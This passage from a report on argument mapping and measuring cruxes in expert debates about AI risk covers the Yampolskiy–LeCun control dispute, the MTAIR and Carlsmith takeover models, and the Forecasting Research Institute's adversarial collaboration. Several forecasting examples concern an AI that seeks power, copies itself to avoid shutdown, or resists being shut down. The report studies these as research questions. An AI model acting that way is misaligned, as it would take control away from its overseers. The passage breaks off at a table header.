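The next step is to add the stated reasons, with one claim per box. Yampolskiy argues that control requires software that stays free of bugs, and that one loss of control could be final. The second claim explains why the software would have to be perfect, so it goes underneath the first.

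The mapmaker then looks for gaps in the argument. The usual rule is to fill each gap with the most reasonable premise that closes it. Nothing so far rules out bug-free software, so Koçak and colleagues add the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. But people often do things that nobody has done before, so the argument also needs the premise that nobody will keep AI free of bugs indefinitely. Another unstated premise is that any bug could eventually lead to a loss of control.

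An argument map links each objection to the exact premise it counters. LeCun expects many groups to build AI, so people could use well-behaved systems against any that go rogue. If he is right, one loss of control need not be final. He also expects AI to improve gradually, which would let engineers add guardrails while the systems are still about as smart as a cat, and this counters the premise that any bug could be disastrous.

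Finally, the mapmaker marks where the two sides part:

| Claim | Supports | Would both accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| **C.** People can't keep superintelligent AI under control in the long run | (conclusion) | No |
| **1.** Control requires software that stays free of bugs for a century or more | C, together with 2 and 3 | No |
| **1a.** One loss of control could be final | 1, together with 1b | No: good AIs could stop rogue ones |
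| **1b.** Any bug could eventually cause a loss of control (unstated) | 1, together with 1a | No: engineers can add guardrails in time |
| **2.** Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (unstated) | C, together with 1 and 3 | Probably |
| **3.** Nobody will manage it with AI either (unstated) | C, together with 1 and 2 | Probably |

LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement, so his argument doesn't depend on software being bug-free. The two men should therefore debate 1a and 1b rather than whether bug-free software is possible.

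Argument maps can be drawn in the style taught to students in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018). A green bracket joins premises that need each other, a red bracket marks an objection, and a dashed border marks an unstated premise. Premises that support the conclusion independently get separate brackets. Yampolskiy also argued that an AI able to modify itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, which would defeat any guarantee about its behaviour. This argument would go in its own branch, because refuting the argument about bugs wouldn't refute it.

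Another analyst might map the same arguments differently. Hahn, Madsen and Reed (2022), in *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond*, point out that even a moderately complex text usually has no single underlying structure. They would judge a map by whether it is adequate for its purpose. When the purpose is to report a dispute, a sensible test is whether both sides accept the map as a fair account of what they think.

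### What different maps can represent

Argument diagrams are older than computers. In 1913, the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for charting the evidence in a court case. In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated the facts behind a claim from the "warrant", the general rule that justifies inferring the claim from those facts. Later diagrams differ mainly in what their boxes contain.

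Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems (IBIS) in 1970 to help groups with planning and political decisions. An IBIS map starts with a question, called an issue, and lists the possible answers, called positions, below it. The arguments for and against each position go below that position. If the issue is "How should governments keep advanced AI under control?", the positions might be to ban it, to require safety tests at each stage, or to leave the matter to developers. Yampolskiy's argument would support a ban and count against relying on tests. If somebody then asks whether governments could enforce a ban, that question becomes a new issue.

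This form suits disputes with more than two possible answers. But it treats an argument as one unit, so a reader can't see that Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about premise 1a and probably agree about premise 2.

Robert Horn's maps of the debate over whether computers can think show how large a debate the method can cover. From 1992 to 1997 his team read more than 400 articles and books, extracted 801 arguments by over 380 authors, and sorted them into 77 regions such as "Can computers be creative?" The result was seven maps and a handbook. Horn, Yoshimi and Deering (1997) presented the approach to cognitive scientists in *Using Argumentation Analysis to Examine History and Status of a Major Debate*. Saygin (2001), in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*, explains that the maps were useful because the arguments spanned decades and disciplines, and few people could claim to know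 them all.

Horn's maps name the author of each argument, so they also show who has answered whom. They don't show how many experts find an argument convincing, or how convincing they find it. An argument gets a box whether one philosopher made it in 1970 or half the field accepts it.

A map whose nodes carry probabilities can include strength of belief. In the usual version, a Bayesian network, each node is an uncertain question, and an arrow from one node to another means that the answer to the first changes the probability of the second. Suppose the map has just two nodes, whether AI improves gradually and whether it causes a catastrophe. Here are three invented experts:

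| Expert | Chance that progress is gradual | Catastrophe if gradual | Catastrophe if sudden | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 80% | 2% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Omar | 30% | 2% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Hugo | 80% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Omar's overall figure is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 30%, or 21.6%. He and Hugo have almost the same forecast but disagree with Priya for different reasons. Omar shares her view of how the world works but expects faster progress. Hugo expects the same progress as Priya but thinks its speed doesn't affect the outcome, so he would delete the arrow. Evidence about the speed of progress could therefore bring Omar's and Priya's forecasts closer, but it wouldn't change Hugo's.

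### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to map the whole debate about catastrophic risks from AI in this way. It extended a 2019 diagram of some of the main cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a model based on a literature review and conversations with experts.

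The model begins with general beliefs about intelligence, including analogies such as human evolution, and with developments such as faster hardware. These feed into questions about when and how people will build high-level machine intelligence, whether its abilities will jump suddenly, and whether training will produce systems that pursue goals of their own. The model includes safety research at this stage because it might change some of the answers. It ends with scenarios in which things could go wrong. In one group, an AI, or a coalition, gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and in another, people gradually lose control.

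For example, experts disagree about whether advanced AI will act as an agent with goals. The answer affects whether the AI would try to improve itself, which affects how likely a very fast takeoff is, which affects the chance of catastrophe. An arrow on the map means that information about one question should change the estimate for another, not necessarily that one causes the other.

The 2022 report is mainly a map of the questions. The project's software could hold probabilities for every node, and the team planned to collect them from experts and calculate the chance of each outcome. But the team concluded that it first needed to find out what experts meant by their terms, since a date for "high-level machine intelligence" is little use if people define it differently. It tried an exercise in which people sorted cards with AI terms into groups and explained their choices, at first only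 with its own members.

The project later quantified a much narrower argument, from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the resulting model. Users estimate six probabilities. The first is that people will be able to build AI that can plan and act strategically, and the last is that a takeover would destroy humanity's potential. Each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the model multiplies the six together. With estimates from people who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, the model gave a median chance of catastrophe of about 9%, with large differences between reviewers.

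Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can create a large disagreement without a large crux. Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance ends up at 26%, while someone who gives each 60% ends up at 4.7%. The forecasts differ by a factor of more than five, but the two people are only 20 percentage points apart on each step. Agreeing on any one step would leave most of the gap.

A few reviewers have no result in the model because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem. This is a serious difficulty for any shared map. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that people often disagree because they think in different basic concepts. One person might think about "institutional competence" in general, while another thinks separately about how governments would handle two different crises. The essay recommends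 having each expert build a map and then forecast on the other's. This takes more time but avoids making one side argue in the other's terms.

A skeptic may find no specific flaw in an argument and still distrust it, because long, abstract arguments are often wrong in unexpected ways. This kind of doubt isn't about any one premise, so the Carlsmith model lets users give weight to broad "outside view" considerations as well as to the six steps. This is better than leaving such doubts out, but much of the estimate then depends on a weight whose underlying reasons are not mapped.

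### Extracting arguments with language models

Carlsmith spent months building his model by hand, according to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter about automating such work. Koçak and colleagues automated a related task, using language models to extract arguments about AI from 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026.

The models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then independently extracted the guest's conclusions and premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 relevant conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each. The models sorted the premises into five types:

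| Type | What it is about | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was true | New technologies have always led to countermeasures |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | What leads to what | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative AI, as a spam filter blocks spam |
| Definitional | What a term covers | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science |
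| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable to interaction with AI |

The method then compares an optimist's argument with a pessimist's to find divergences, which are incompatible claims about the same point. A root divergence doesn't depend on any other divergence, while a derivative divergence would disappear if the two people settled the root it depends on.

For LeCun and Yampolskiy, the models found seven divergences, three of which are roots. One root is whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four other divergences derive from it, including whether engineers can reliably make AI obey people. The other two roots are whether good AIs can stop rogue ones, and whether the long history of countermeasures applies to threats that allow no second chance. These two don't look independent, because in both LeCun disputes the premise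 that there is no second chance, and accepting it would probably end both disputes.

The full analysis covers three debates. The table gives each premise type's share of the root divergences, with its share of all premises in brackets. The first number is larger for types that cause a disproportionate share of the disagreement.

| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
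| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

(The 33% for companionship is a share of all divergences, not only roots.)

On existential risk, about two-thirds of the roots are causal claims or forecasts. Optimists and pessimists mostly agree that extinction would be terrible, but disagree about how AI will develop and whether people can control it. In the 2023 project on AI risk, months of direct exchange between opposing experts pointed to much the same conclusion.

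Values matter more in the companionship debate. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected that real human contact is better. He didn't dispute her measurements, so more data on loneliness wouldn't resolve his objection. Definitions also caused a disproportionate amount of the disagreement, because people differed over what counts as a genuine relationship.

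But causal claims were still the largest source of disagreement about companionship. The extra disagreement over values and definitions could also be due to chance, because the analysis compared only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and colleagues report that neither excess is statistically significant. The result for existential risk is much firmer.

### How far to trust the extracted arguments

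Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models extracted from 30 of the summaries. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of the 109 arguments. In June 2026, after improvements to the method, they accepted 196 of 200 arguments from the same summaries without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into premises, though a test on new summaries would have been stronger evidence.

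The students didn't check the summaries against the original conversations, and they didn't judge the divergences, which the main findings depend on. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude had both found 74% of the conflicts on the final list, and they agreed on the exact location of 60%. When they found the same conflict, they usually gave it the same type. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single comparison.

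Some of the labels are questionable too. The dispute over whether past countermeasures are a guide to AI is about what will happen next, but the models classed it as factual. Relabelling it as a forecast would strengthen the finding about existential risk.

The unstated premises that the models added are a bigger worry. They added at least one to the arguments for 76% of conclusions, on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent, so a speaker who hadn't thought the matter through would seem more logical than they were. The models inferred about 43% of evaluative premises but only 5% of forecasts. The findings about values therefore depend most on these inferences, which the speakers never had a chance to correct.

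Even an accurate map of what someone said may not show why they believe it. Kuyda had a company to promote, and other guests had reputations to protect. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only to analyse expressed reasoning. The same limit applies to language models. *Glassbox* (2026), which adds argument maps to their answers, warns that the maps show a model's stated reasoning and not its internal computation.

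The method paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as conflicting. For companionship, only 26% of pairs conflicted, so in most of them both speakers could have been right. Most of the paired speakers had never debated each other. In a real conversation they could have clarified what they meant, which would have removed some conflicts and added others. The pairing also doesn't account for dates. A guest who doubted in 2018 that powerful AI was near may have changed their mind by 2026, but the analysis can still pair the old forecast with another speaker's new one.

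The method also produces far more material than anyone can read, including 19,499 divergences on existential risk alone. To make this manageable, the models grouped the arguments by causal story, which still left 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic stories about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues then matched the two sides by hand under a few underlying questions. This last step makes the results readable, and it relies on the researchers' own judgment.

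Argument-mapping software has struggled with large debates for years. Hahn and colleagues note that Rationale, a program for mapping individual arguments, works well only on a small scale. Debategraph shows only the part of a map around one idea. Kialo, a debating website, has attracted a large audience by simplifying arguments so much that it leaves little flexibility.

### Whether maps help readers

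Controlled experiments suggest that maps help people remember arguments for a short time. In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (2013), Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart randomly gave 131 students either a text or a map containing 30 claims from Horn's work on whether computers can think. Among students in a lecture hall, those who studied the map for ten minutes scored 8.0 out of 28 on a memory test, compared with 5.8 for those who studied the text. But the map didn't help them judge whether a claim supported or opposed the conclusion, and both groups did little better than guessing.

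A second experiment, which used material on whether aggression has biological causes, also varied the number of claims. With 30 claims, map readers scored 10.8 out of 24 and text readers scored 7.8. With 50 claims, the scores fell to 6.5 and 5.3. A week later, the map readers' advantage was no longer statistically clear.

People may learn more from making argument maps than from reading them. Cullen and colleagues followed 105 Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar on mapping philosophical arguments. These students gained an average of 2.6 correct answers on a law-school reasoning test, while 56 similar students who didn't take the seminar gained 0.5. But the researchers couldn't assign students at random, and the seminar also included hours of practice and detailed feedback every week, so it's unclear how much the diagrams contributed.

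The most relevant experiment, *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tested whether maps help people catch an AI's mistakes. The 204 participants answered puzzles, read an AI's reasoning as either a map or a text with the same content, and could then change their answers. The reasoning led to a wrong answer a third of the time. On hard verbal puzzles, map readers accepted the wrong answer about 20 percentage points less often than text readers. The map made no clear difference on easy verbal puzzles, and it made people worse at correcting errors on visual puzzles.

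Participants were less satisfied with the maps on verbal puzzles, where they helped, and more satisfied on visual ones, where they did harm. Organisers therefore shouldn't choose a format just by asking readers which they like. Maps might help with disputes about AI risk, which are hard and mostly verbal, but the puzzles had known answers and took only minutes. None of these experiments tested whether a map of an expert disagreement leads to a better policy decision.

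Participants in a design study for *Graphionale* complained about too many boxes in the map, and one suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. A report could print a map of that size, showing only the premises on which the camps differ, and put the rest online.

On its own, a small map doesn't show how widely experts hold each view, so Hahn and colleagues propose giving the finished map to a broad sample of researchers, who would rate the strength of each argument and their confidence in each theory. Policymakers would receive the map and the poll results together. In a pilot, the team mapped evidence from four papers on whether people understand "40 out of 100" better than "40%", but didn't run the poll.

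## Finding cruxes and measuring how much they matter

An argument map shows where two people's reasoning conflicts, but not how much settling one of the points would change either person's view. To estimate this, researchers who look for cruxes ask people what would change their minds, turn the answers into forecasting questions, and calculate how much each question matters.

### The double crux conversation

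The informal precursor to this work is double crux, a conversation technique that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed for its courses. CFAR was still experimenting with the details when it published its first full explanation. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes the goal as finding a second statement that the two people also disagree about and that is crucial to both their beliefs.

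A later guide, *Double Crux*, starts with a stalled argument. One person wants to spend more on space exploration, and the other calls it a decadent waste. Suppose each explains what would change their mind. The first would drop the idea if space research had produced few inventions useful on Earth, and the second would support it if it had produced many. They disagree about how many there have been, so they have found a double crux and can look at the evidence.

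In a report, the crux is the part that other people can use. It may matter little to the conversation itself. One commenter suspected that the technique helps mainly by giving people something to do besides trying to win.

Few forecasts depend on a single fact in this all-or-nothing way. Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe might move to 15% or 28% after learning something new, so researchers need to both find cruxes and measure how much they matter.

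### From a worry to a forecasting question

McCaslin and colleagues used one-hour interviews to look for cruxes. The interviewer first recorded the expert's forecast on the ultimate question, without asking for reasons, and then discussed what was driving the risk. Next, the expert brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a chosen year and would raise the forecast a lot. Interviewers sometimes asked experts who were already very worried for reassuring events instead. The expert picked the best idea, added detail, and gave a new forecast assuming the event had happened. There was a $1,000 prize for producing one of the most valuable questions.

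Rosenberg and colleagues paired concerned participants with skeptics for video calls every two weeks, in which they summarised each other's views and then proposed cruxes. The calls and an online forum helped produce about 250 ideas, and the researchers eventually collected forecasts on 37 questions.

An expert's idea is usually too vague to forecast, so question writers have to add a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. One expert McCaslin and colleagues interviewed suggested an AI accident that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $1 billion. In the final version, the question writers set a deadline of 2050, required the financial damage to occur within one year, and excluded accidents that later analysis attributed entirely to human error or malice. They compared several versions of each question and looked for ways the official answer could be "yes" when the feared event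 hadn't happened, or "no" when it had. They also adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain, since people learn little from an answer they already expect.

Making a question easy to resolve can change its subject. Another expert's crux was the arrival of AI that can plan and understands its strategic situation, as Joe Carlsmith had defined it. The finished question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed. This question is much easier to check, but forecasters have to predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as the technology.

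A crux also mustn't include the ultimate question, U. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of a crux that resolves "yes" only if both U and some other event happen. A "yes" would settle U, but only because U is part of the crux.

### The numbers and the coherence check

Measuring a crux takes four numbers: the forecast on the ultimate question, P(U); the chance that the crux happens, P(C); and the two conditional forecasts, P(U given C) and P(U given not C). Like Ana's forecasts about the used car, coherent conditional forecasts average back to the original one:

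P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues asked for only the first three numbers and calculated the fourth. In one example, Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. The "yes" branch contributes 0.35 × 28%, or 9.8 points, of her 20%. The other 10.2 points must come from the remaining 65% of cases, so her forecast after a "no" is 10.2 / 0.65, or 15.7%.

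Some sets of answers fail this test. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance of leaving work on time, a 10% chance that the last meeting ends by 5:30, and a 50% chance of leaving on time if it does. The last two figures imply at least a 5% chance of leaving on time, so the formula gives an impossible −4.4% chance of leaving on time if the meeting runs late. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people to revise such answers. Of 647 sets, they discarded six that stayed incoherent and seven more that implied complete certainty after a "no".

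Thirteen out of 647 is a low failure rate, but the check is weak because any three answers that aren't impossible together will pass. Calculating the fourth number from the other three can also magnify a small error. If P(U) is 20% and P(C) is 80%, a conditional forecast of 22% after a "yes" implies 12% after a "no". If the person says 24% instead, the implied figure drops to 4%. Asking for all four numbers takes longer but shows whether the person believes the fourth.

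*The promise of conditional forecasting* favors keeping inconsistent answers as information. In its example, an expert's forecast rises from 10% to 13% after working through a related question. This is a good reason to ask the question, but scoring the crux on the uncorrected numbers is risky. If the expert would forecast 13% whichever way the related question is answered, the crux makes no difference, yet the usual formula, starting from the old 10%, would give it 1.4% of the maximum possible value. The expert should settle on 13% as the starting forecast before the crux is scored.

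A conditional forecast can also reflect what an event reveals, as well as what it causes. A new AI law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to force politicians to act. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took such clues into account. So a participant who forecast a higher risk if a law passed didn't necessarily think the law would do harm.

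### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects learning the answer to a crux to change their own forecast. An event that would change the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen has a low VOI, and so does a likely event that would barely change it.

The measure is built on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If *p* is the right probability, the expected gain from switching to it from *q* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

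KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

VOI averages this gain over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

VOI depends heavily on the probability a person initially gives U. Someone who is nearly sure that a catastrophe won't happen has little left to learn, even from the answer to U itself. The value of learning that answer is the maximum VOI, and it is about 70 times as large for a person at 25% as for a person at 0.1%. Both reports therefore also give the percent of maximum, which is a person's VOI divided by their maximum VOI.

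The maximum is the same as the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The reports' calculations use base 10, which changes the VOI but not the percent of maximum. For coherent forecasts, VOI equals the expected fall in entropy, so the percent of maximum is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

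Rosenberg and colleagues give two cases to show what their results mean:

| | Concerned expert | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 25% | 1% |
| P(C) | 20% | 20% |
| P(U given C) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| P(U given not C) | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Entropy now, in bits | 0.8113 | 0.0808 |
| Entropy if C happens | 0.3353 | 0.2126 |
| Entropy if C doesn't happen | 0.8776 | 0.0384 |
| Expected entropy afterwards | 0.7691 | 0.0733 |
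| Share of uncertainty removed | 5.2% | 9.3% |

The KL formula gives 5.2% and 9.5%. The skeptic's two results differ slightly because the rounded conditional forecasts average to 1.002% instead of 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues meant the cases to match 5.29% and 9.53%, the scores of a typical participant's own best crux in each group, so they clearly used the KL formula.

McCaslin and colleagues describe the same measure, but one of their footnotes wrongly equates the KL term for a "yes" with the fall in entropy after a "yes". In the skeptic's case, a "yes" raises the entropy from 0.0808 to 0.2126 bits, so the fall is negative, but a KL term can never be negative. The two quantities match only when averaged over both answers.

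In the example of Ana and Ben's car, the mechanic's check for rust would, by the same measure, remove 47% of Ana's uncertainty about whether the car will last, but only 6% of Ben's. The concerned expert's crux is therefore about as informative as the rust check would be to Ben.

At the other extreme, a participant called Eve in the data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance to a crux about AI-enabled cyberattacks, but her forecast would have stayed at 3% if the attacks happened, so the crux's VOI for her was zero.

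"Value of information" also has an older meaning in decision theory, where information is valuable if it could lead to a better decision. Jackson (2024), in *voi for Value of Information calculation*, describes methods for estimating the expected value of obtaining more information in this sense. Suppose a government will pay for a precaution if the risk exceeds 2%. The concerned expert's forecast will be above 2% whatever the answer, so the crux has no value for this decision. The skeptic's forecast would rise above 2% after a "yes", so a government relying on that forecast might pay a good deal to learn the answer early.

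### Value of discrimination

A crux can matter a great deal to two people without bringing them any closer together. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to change the gap between their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the disagreement between forecasts *a* and *b* by adding the KL divergences in both directions:

D(*a*, *b*) = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

This is what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. It equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds.

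VOD is today's disagreement minus the expected disagreement after the answer. The two people may give C different probabilities, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds, written *m* here:

VOD = D now − [*m* × D if C happens + (1 − *m*) × D if it doesn't]

Dividing by D now gives the percent of maximum. If VOD is positive, C is a convergent crux, and the two people should disagree less once they know the answer. If it is negative, C is a divergent crux, and they should disagree more.

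In another example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving and Bob gives it 1%. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% whether or not AGI arrives. He puts it at 1% now, but would put it at 60% if AGI arrived and 0.4% if it didn't. Their disagreement about catastrophe is about 1.28 now, and would be zero if AGI arrived and about 1.5 if it didn't. The pooled chance of AGI is 50%, so the expected disagreement is about 0.77. The VOD is therefore about 0.5, or 40% of the maximum.

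### A limit on expected convergence

Alice and Bob can have such a strong convergent crux only because they disagree about how likely it is. If two coherent people give a crux the same probability, they can't expect it to narrow the gap between their forecasts.

To see why, let *a* and *b* be their forecasts now, *a*₁ and *b*₁ their forecasts if C happens, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ their forecasts if it doesn't. Both give C the probability *q*. Each person's conditional forecasts must average back to the current one, and subtracting one person's equation from the other's gives:

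*a* − *b* = *q*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *q*)(*a*₀ − *b*₀)

So the expected future gap equals today's gap if gaps in opposite directions have opposite signs. Ignoring the signs can't make the average smaller, so the expected absolute gap is at least as large as today's. It is strictly larger if one answer would reverse which person has the higher estimate.

Ana and Ben, for example, both gave rust a 25% chance, and their forecasts were 50 points apart. The gap would be 5 points with rust and 65 without it, so the expected gap is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 65 = 50 points. The 25% chance that they end up 45 points closer is balanced by the 75% chance that they end up 15 points further apart.

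The same limit applies to VOD. Its measure of disagreement is jointly convex, so its average over the two answers is never less than its value at the average forecasts. When two coherent people agree about P(C), their VOD therefore can't be above zero. For Ana and Ben it is about −45% of the maximum, so rust counts as a divergent crux under VOD even though the expected gap in percentage points doesn't change.

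When people disagree about P(C), someone has to choose whose probability to use. The choice matters because coherent people can expect someone else's forecast to rise or fall on average, but not their own. If Alice gives C a probability of *q*ᴀ and Bob gives it *q*ʙ, she expects his forecast to change by (*q*ᴀ − *q*ʙ)(*b*₁ − *b*₀). With their numbers, she expects his forecast to rise to almost 60% on average, while he expects it to stay at 1%.

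The same thing happens with two real pairs in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, whose members appear under aliases. Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned, considered whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Claire, a skeptic, and Riley, who was concerned, considered whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The table shows the gaps in percentage points:

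| Pair | Gap now | Gap after "yes" | Gap after "no" | Expected by the skeptic | Expected by the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Alice (invented) | 59.0 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 0.6 |
| Blake and Yael | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Claire and Riley | 30.0 | 15.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 | 30.0 |

In each pair, only one person (Bob, Yael or Riley) would change their view much. That person expects the gap between the two to stay the same on average, while the other expects it to change. Blake saw a 15% chance of the evaluators' finding and Yael saw a 31.5% chance, so Blake expected Yael to be reassured. Claire saw a 1% chance that the researchers would change their minds and Riley saw a 20% chance, so Claire expected Riley to become more worried.

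VOD uses a probability between the two people's own and produces one figure that neither would accept. For Blake and Yael, the pooled chance of a "yes" is 22.17%, and VOD is 5.35% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this into a gap that shrinks from 22.7 to 21.48 points, but the 5.35% applies to the logarithmic measure. Weighting the gaps after a "yes" and after a "no" by their pooled chances gives 21.7 points, which is only slightly different but is the right figure for anyone thinking in percentage points.

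VOD is still convenient for ranking many questions. A report should list both people's expectations next to it, as the table does, because they show who expects to be proved right. Rosenberg and colleagues did something similar with VOI, combining the skeptics' conditional forecasts with the concerned group's probabilities for each crux. On the question about evaluators, this made the skeptics' median VOI about 120 times as large. The concerned group expected the skeptics to learn much more from the answer than the skeptics expected to.

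Organisers who want convergent cruxes should therefore look for events to which the two sides assign different probabilities but which they would interpret in much the same way. This is close to Sabien's original requirement that people disagree about the double crux itself. Such events may be rare. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction, and the short-term questions on which they agreed could not be expected to narrow that disagreement.

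### Where the measurements are weak

Forecasts are hardest to keep coherent when the probabilities are very small. One skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic then realised that the current forecast was too low, and multiplied it by ten. This skeptic applied the coherence rule, but few people would notice the problem unprompted when all the numbers are tiny.

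The scores are also very sensitive to small differences in probability that people can't judge. Suppose someone's forecast is 0.1% and would rise to 1% if a crux happened. The crux scores 1.8% of the maximum if they give it a 1% chance of happening, 3.8% if they give it 2%, and 0.9% if they give it 0.5%. VOD has a similar weakness. If Blake's forecast had been 0.002% instead of 0.2%, the measured disagreement with Yael would have nearly doubled, although the gap between their forecasts would have grown by only 0.2 percentage points.

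Many of the conditional forecasts were hasty. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice about a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Assuming the disasters happened, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The group's median had started at 25%, so the scenario raised it in the quick answers and lowered it in the slower ones. Even the slower answers ranged from 6% to 90%. McCaslin and colleagues screened their 75 questions with even quicker judgments, about a minute each for the superforecasters, and found that the screening only weakly predicted scores in the longer survey.

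More time might make the forecasts steadier, but nobody knows whether it would make them accurate. There is little evidence on how well people make conditional forecasts of any kind.

Loose resolution rules can create false disagreements about the conditional forecasts. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system fighting off a government, while a skeptic pictures a laboratory test that barely meets the definition. Their forecasts after a "yes" will be far apart, even if they would react the same way to the same event. One skeptic gave the question about evaluators a fairly high probability because they expected that AI could meet its conditions "in an underwhelming way". Tighter wording helps, and so would asking each person to describe the most likely way to get a "yes".

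The scores for separate cruxes can't simply be added, because the answers may be related. Two newspapers reporting the same laboratory test might each score 5%, but someone who has read one learns nothing from the other. Cruxes can also be more informative together than their separate scores suggest. If U is whether two coins land the same way up, seeing one coin leaves the forecast at 50%. Each coin alone therefore has a VOI of zero and would be at the bottom of a ranking of single cruxes, even though seeing both resolves U.

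Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations of answers, so nobody can work out from their data how much several answers together would change anyone's mind. McCaslin and colleagues asked a group of superforecasters about four cruxes at once. Each person had to give the probability of all 16 combinations of answers, and a forecast on human extinction for each. The same method would have required 1,024 combinations for ten cruxes, and about 137 billion for the 37 questions that Rosenberg and colleagues used.

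## What the adversarial collaboration on AI risk found

The study by Rosenberg and colleagues was an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree look for tests that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and published the report in 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*.

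After the 2022 tournament on existential risk, critics suggested that many participants had never properly engaged with the case for worrying about AI. The new study tested that explanation for the disagreement and three others: that the camps expected different events by 2030, that they expected different events in the longer run, and that they disagreed about something more fundamental than AI.

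### Who took part

The 11 skeptics had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and argued their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers started their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. They expected its members to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

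The organisers asked participants to spend three to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics had extra preparation, which included reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century could be the most important in history. Most skeptics also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both groups then debated, proposed cruxes and made forecasts on them, spending about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

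### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
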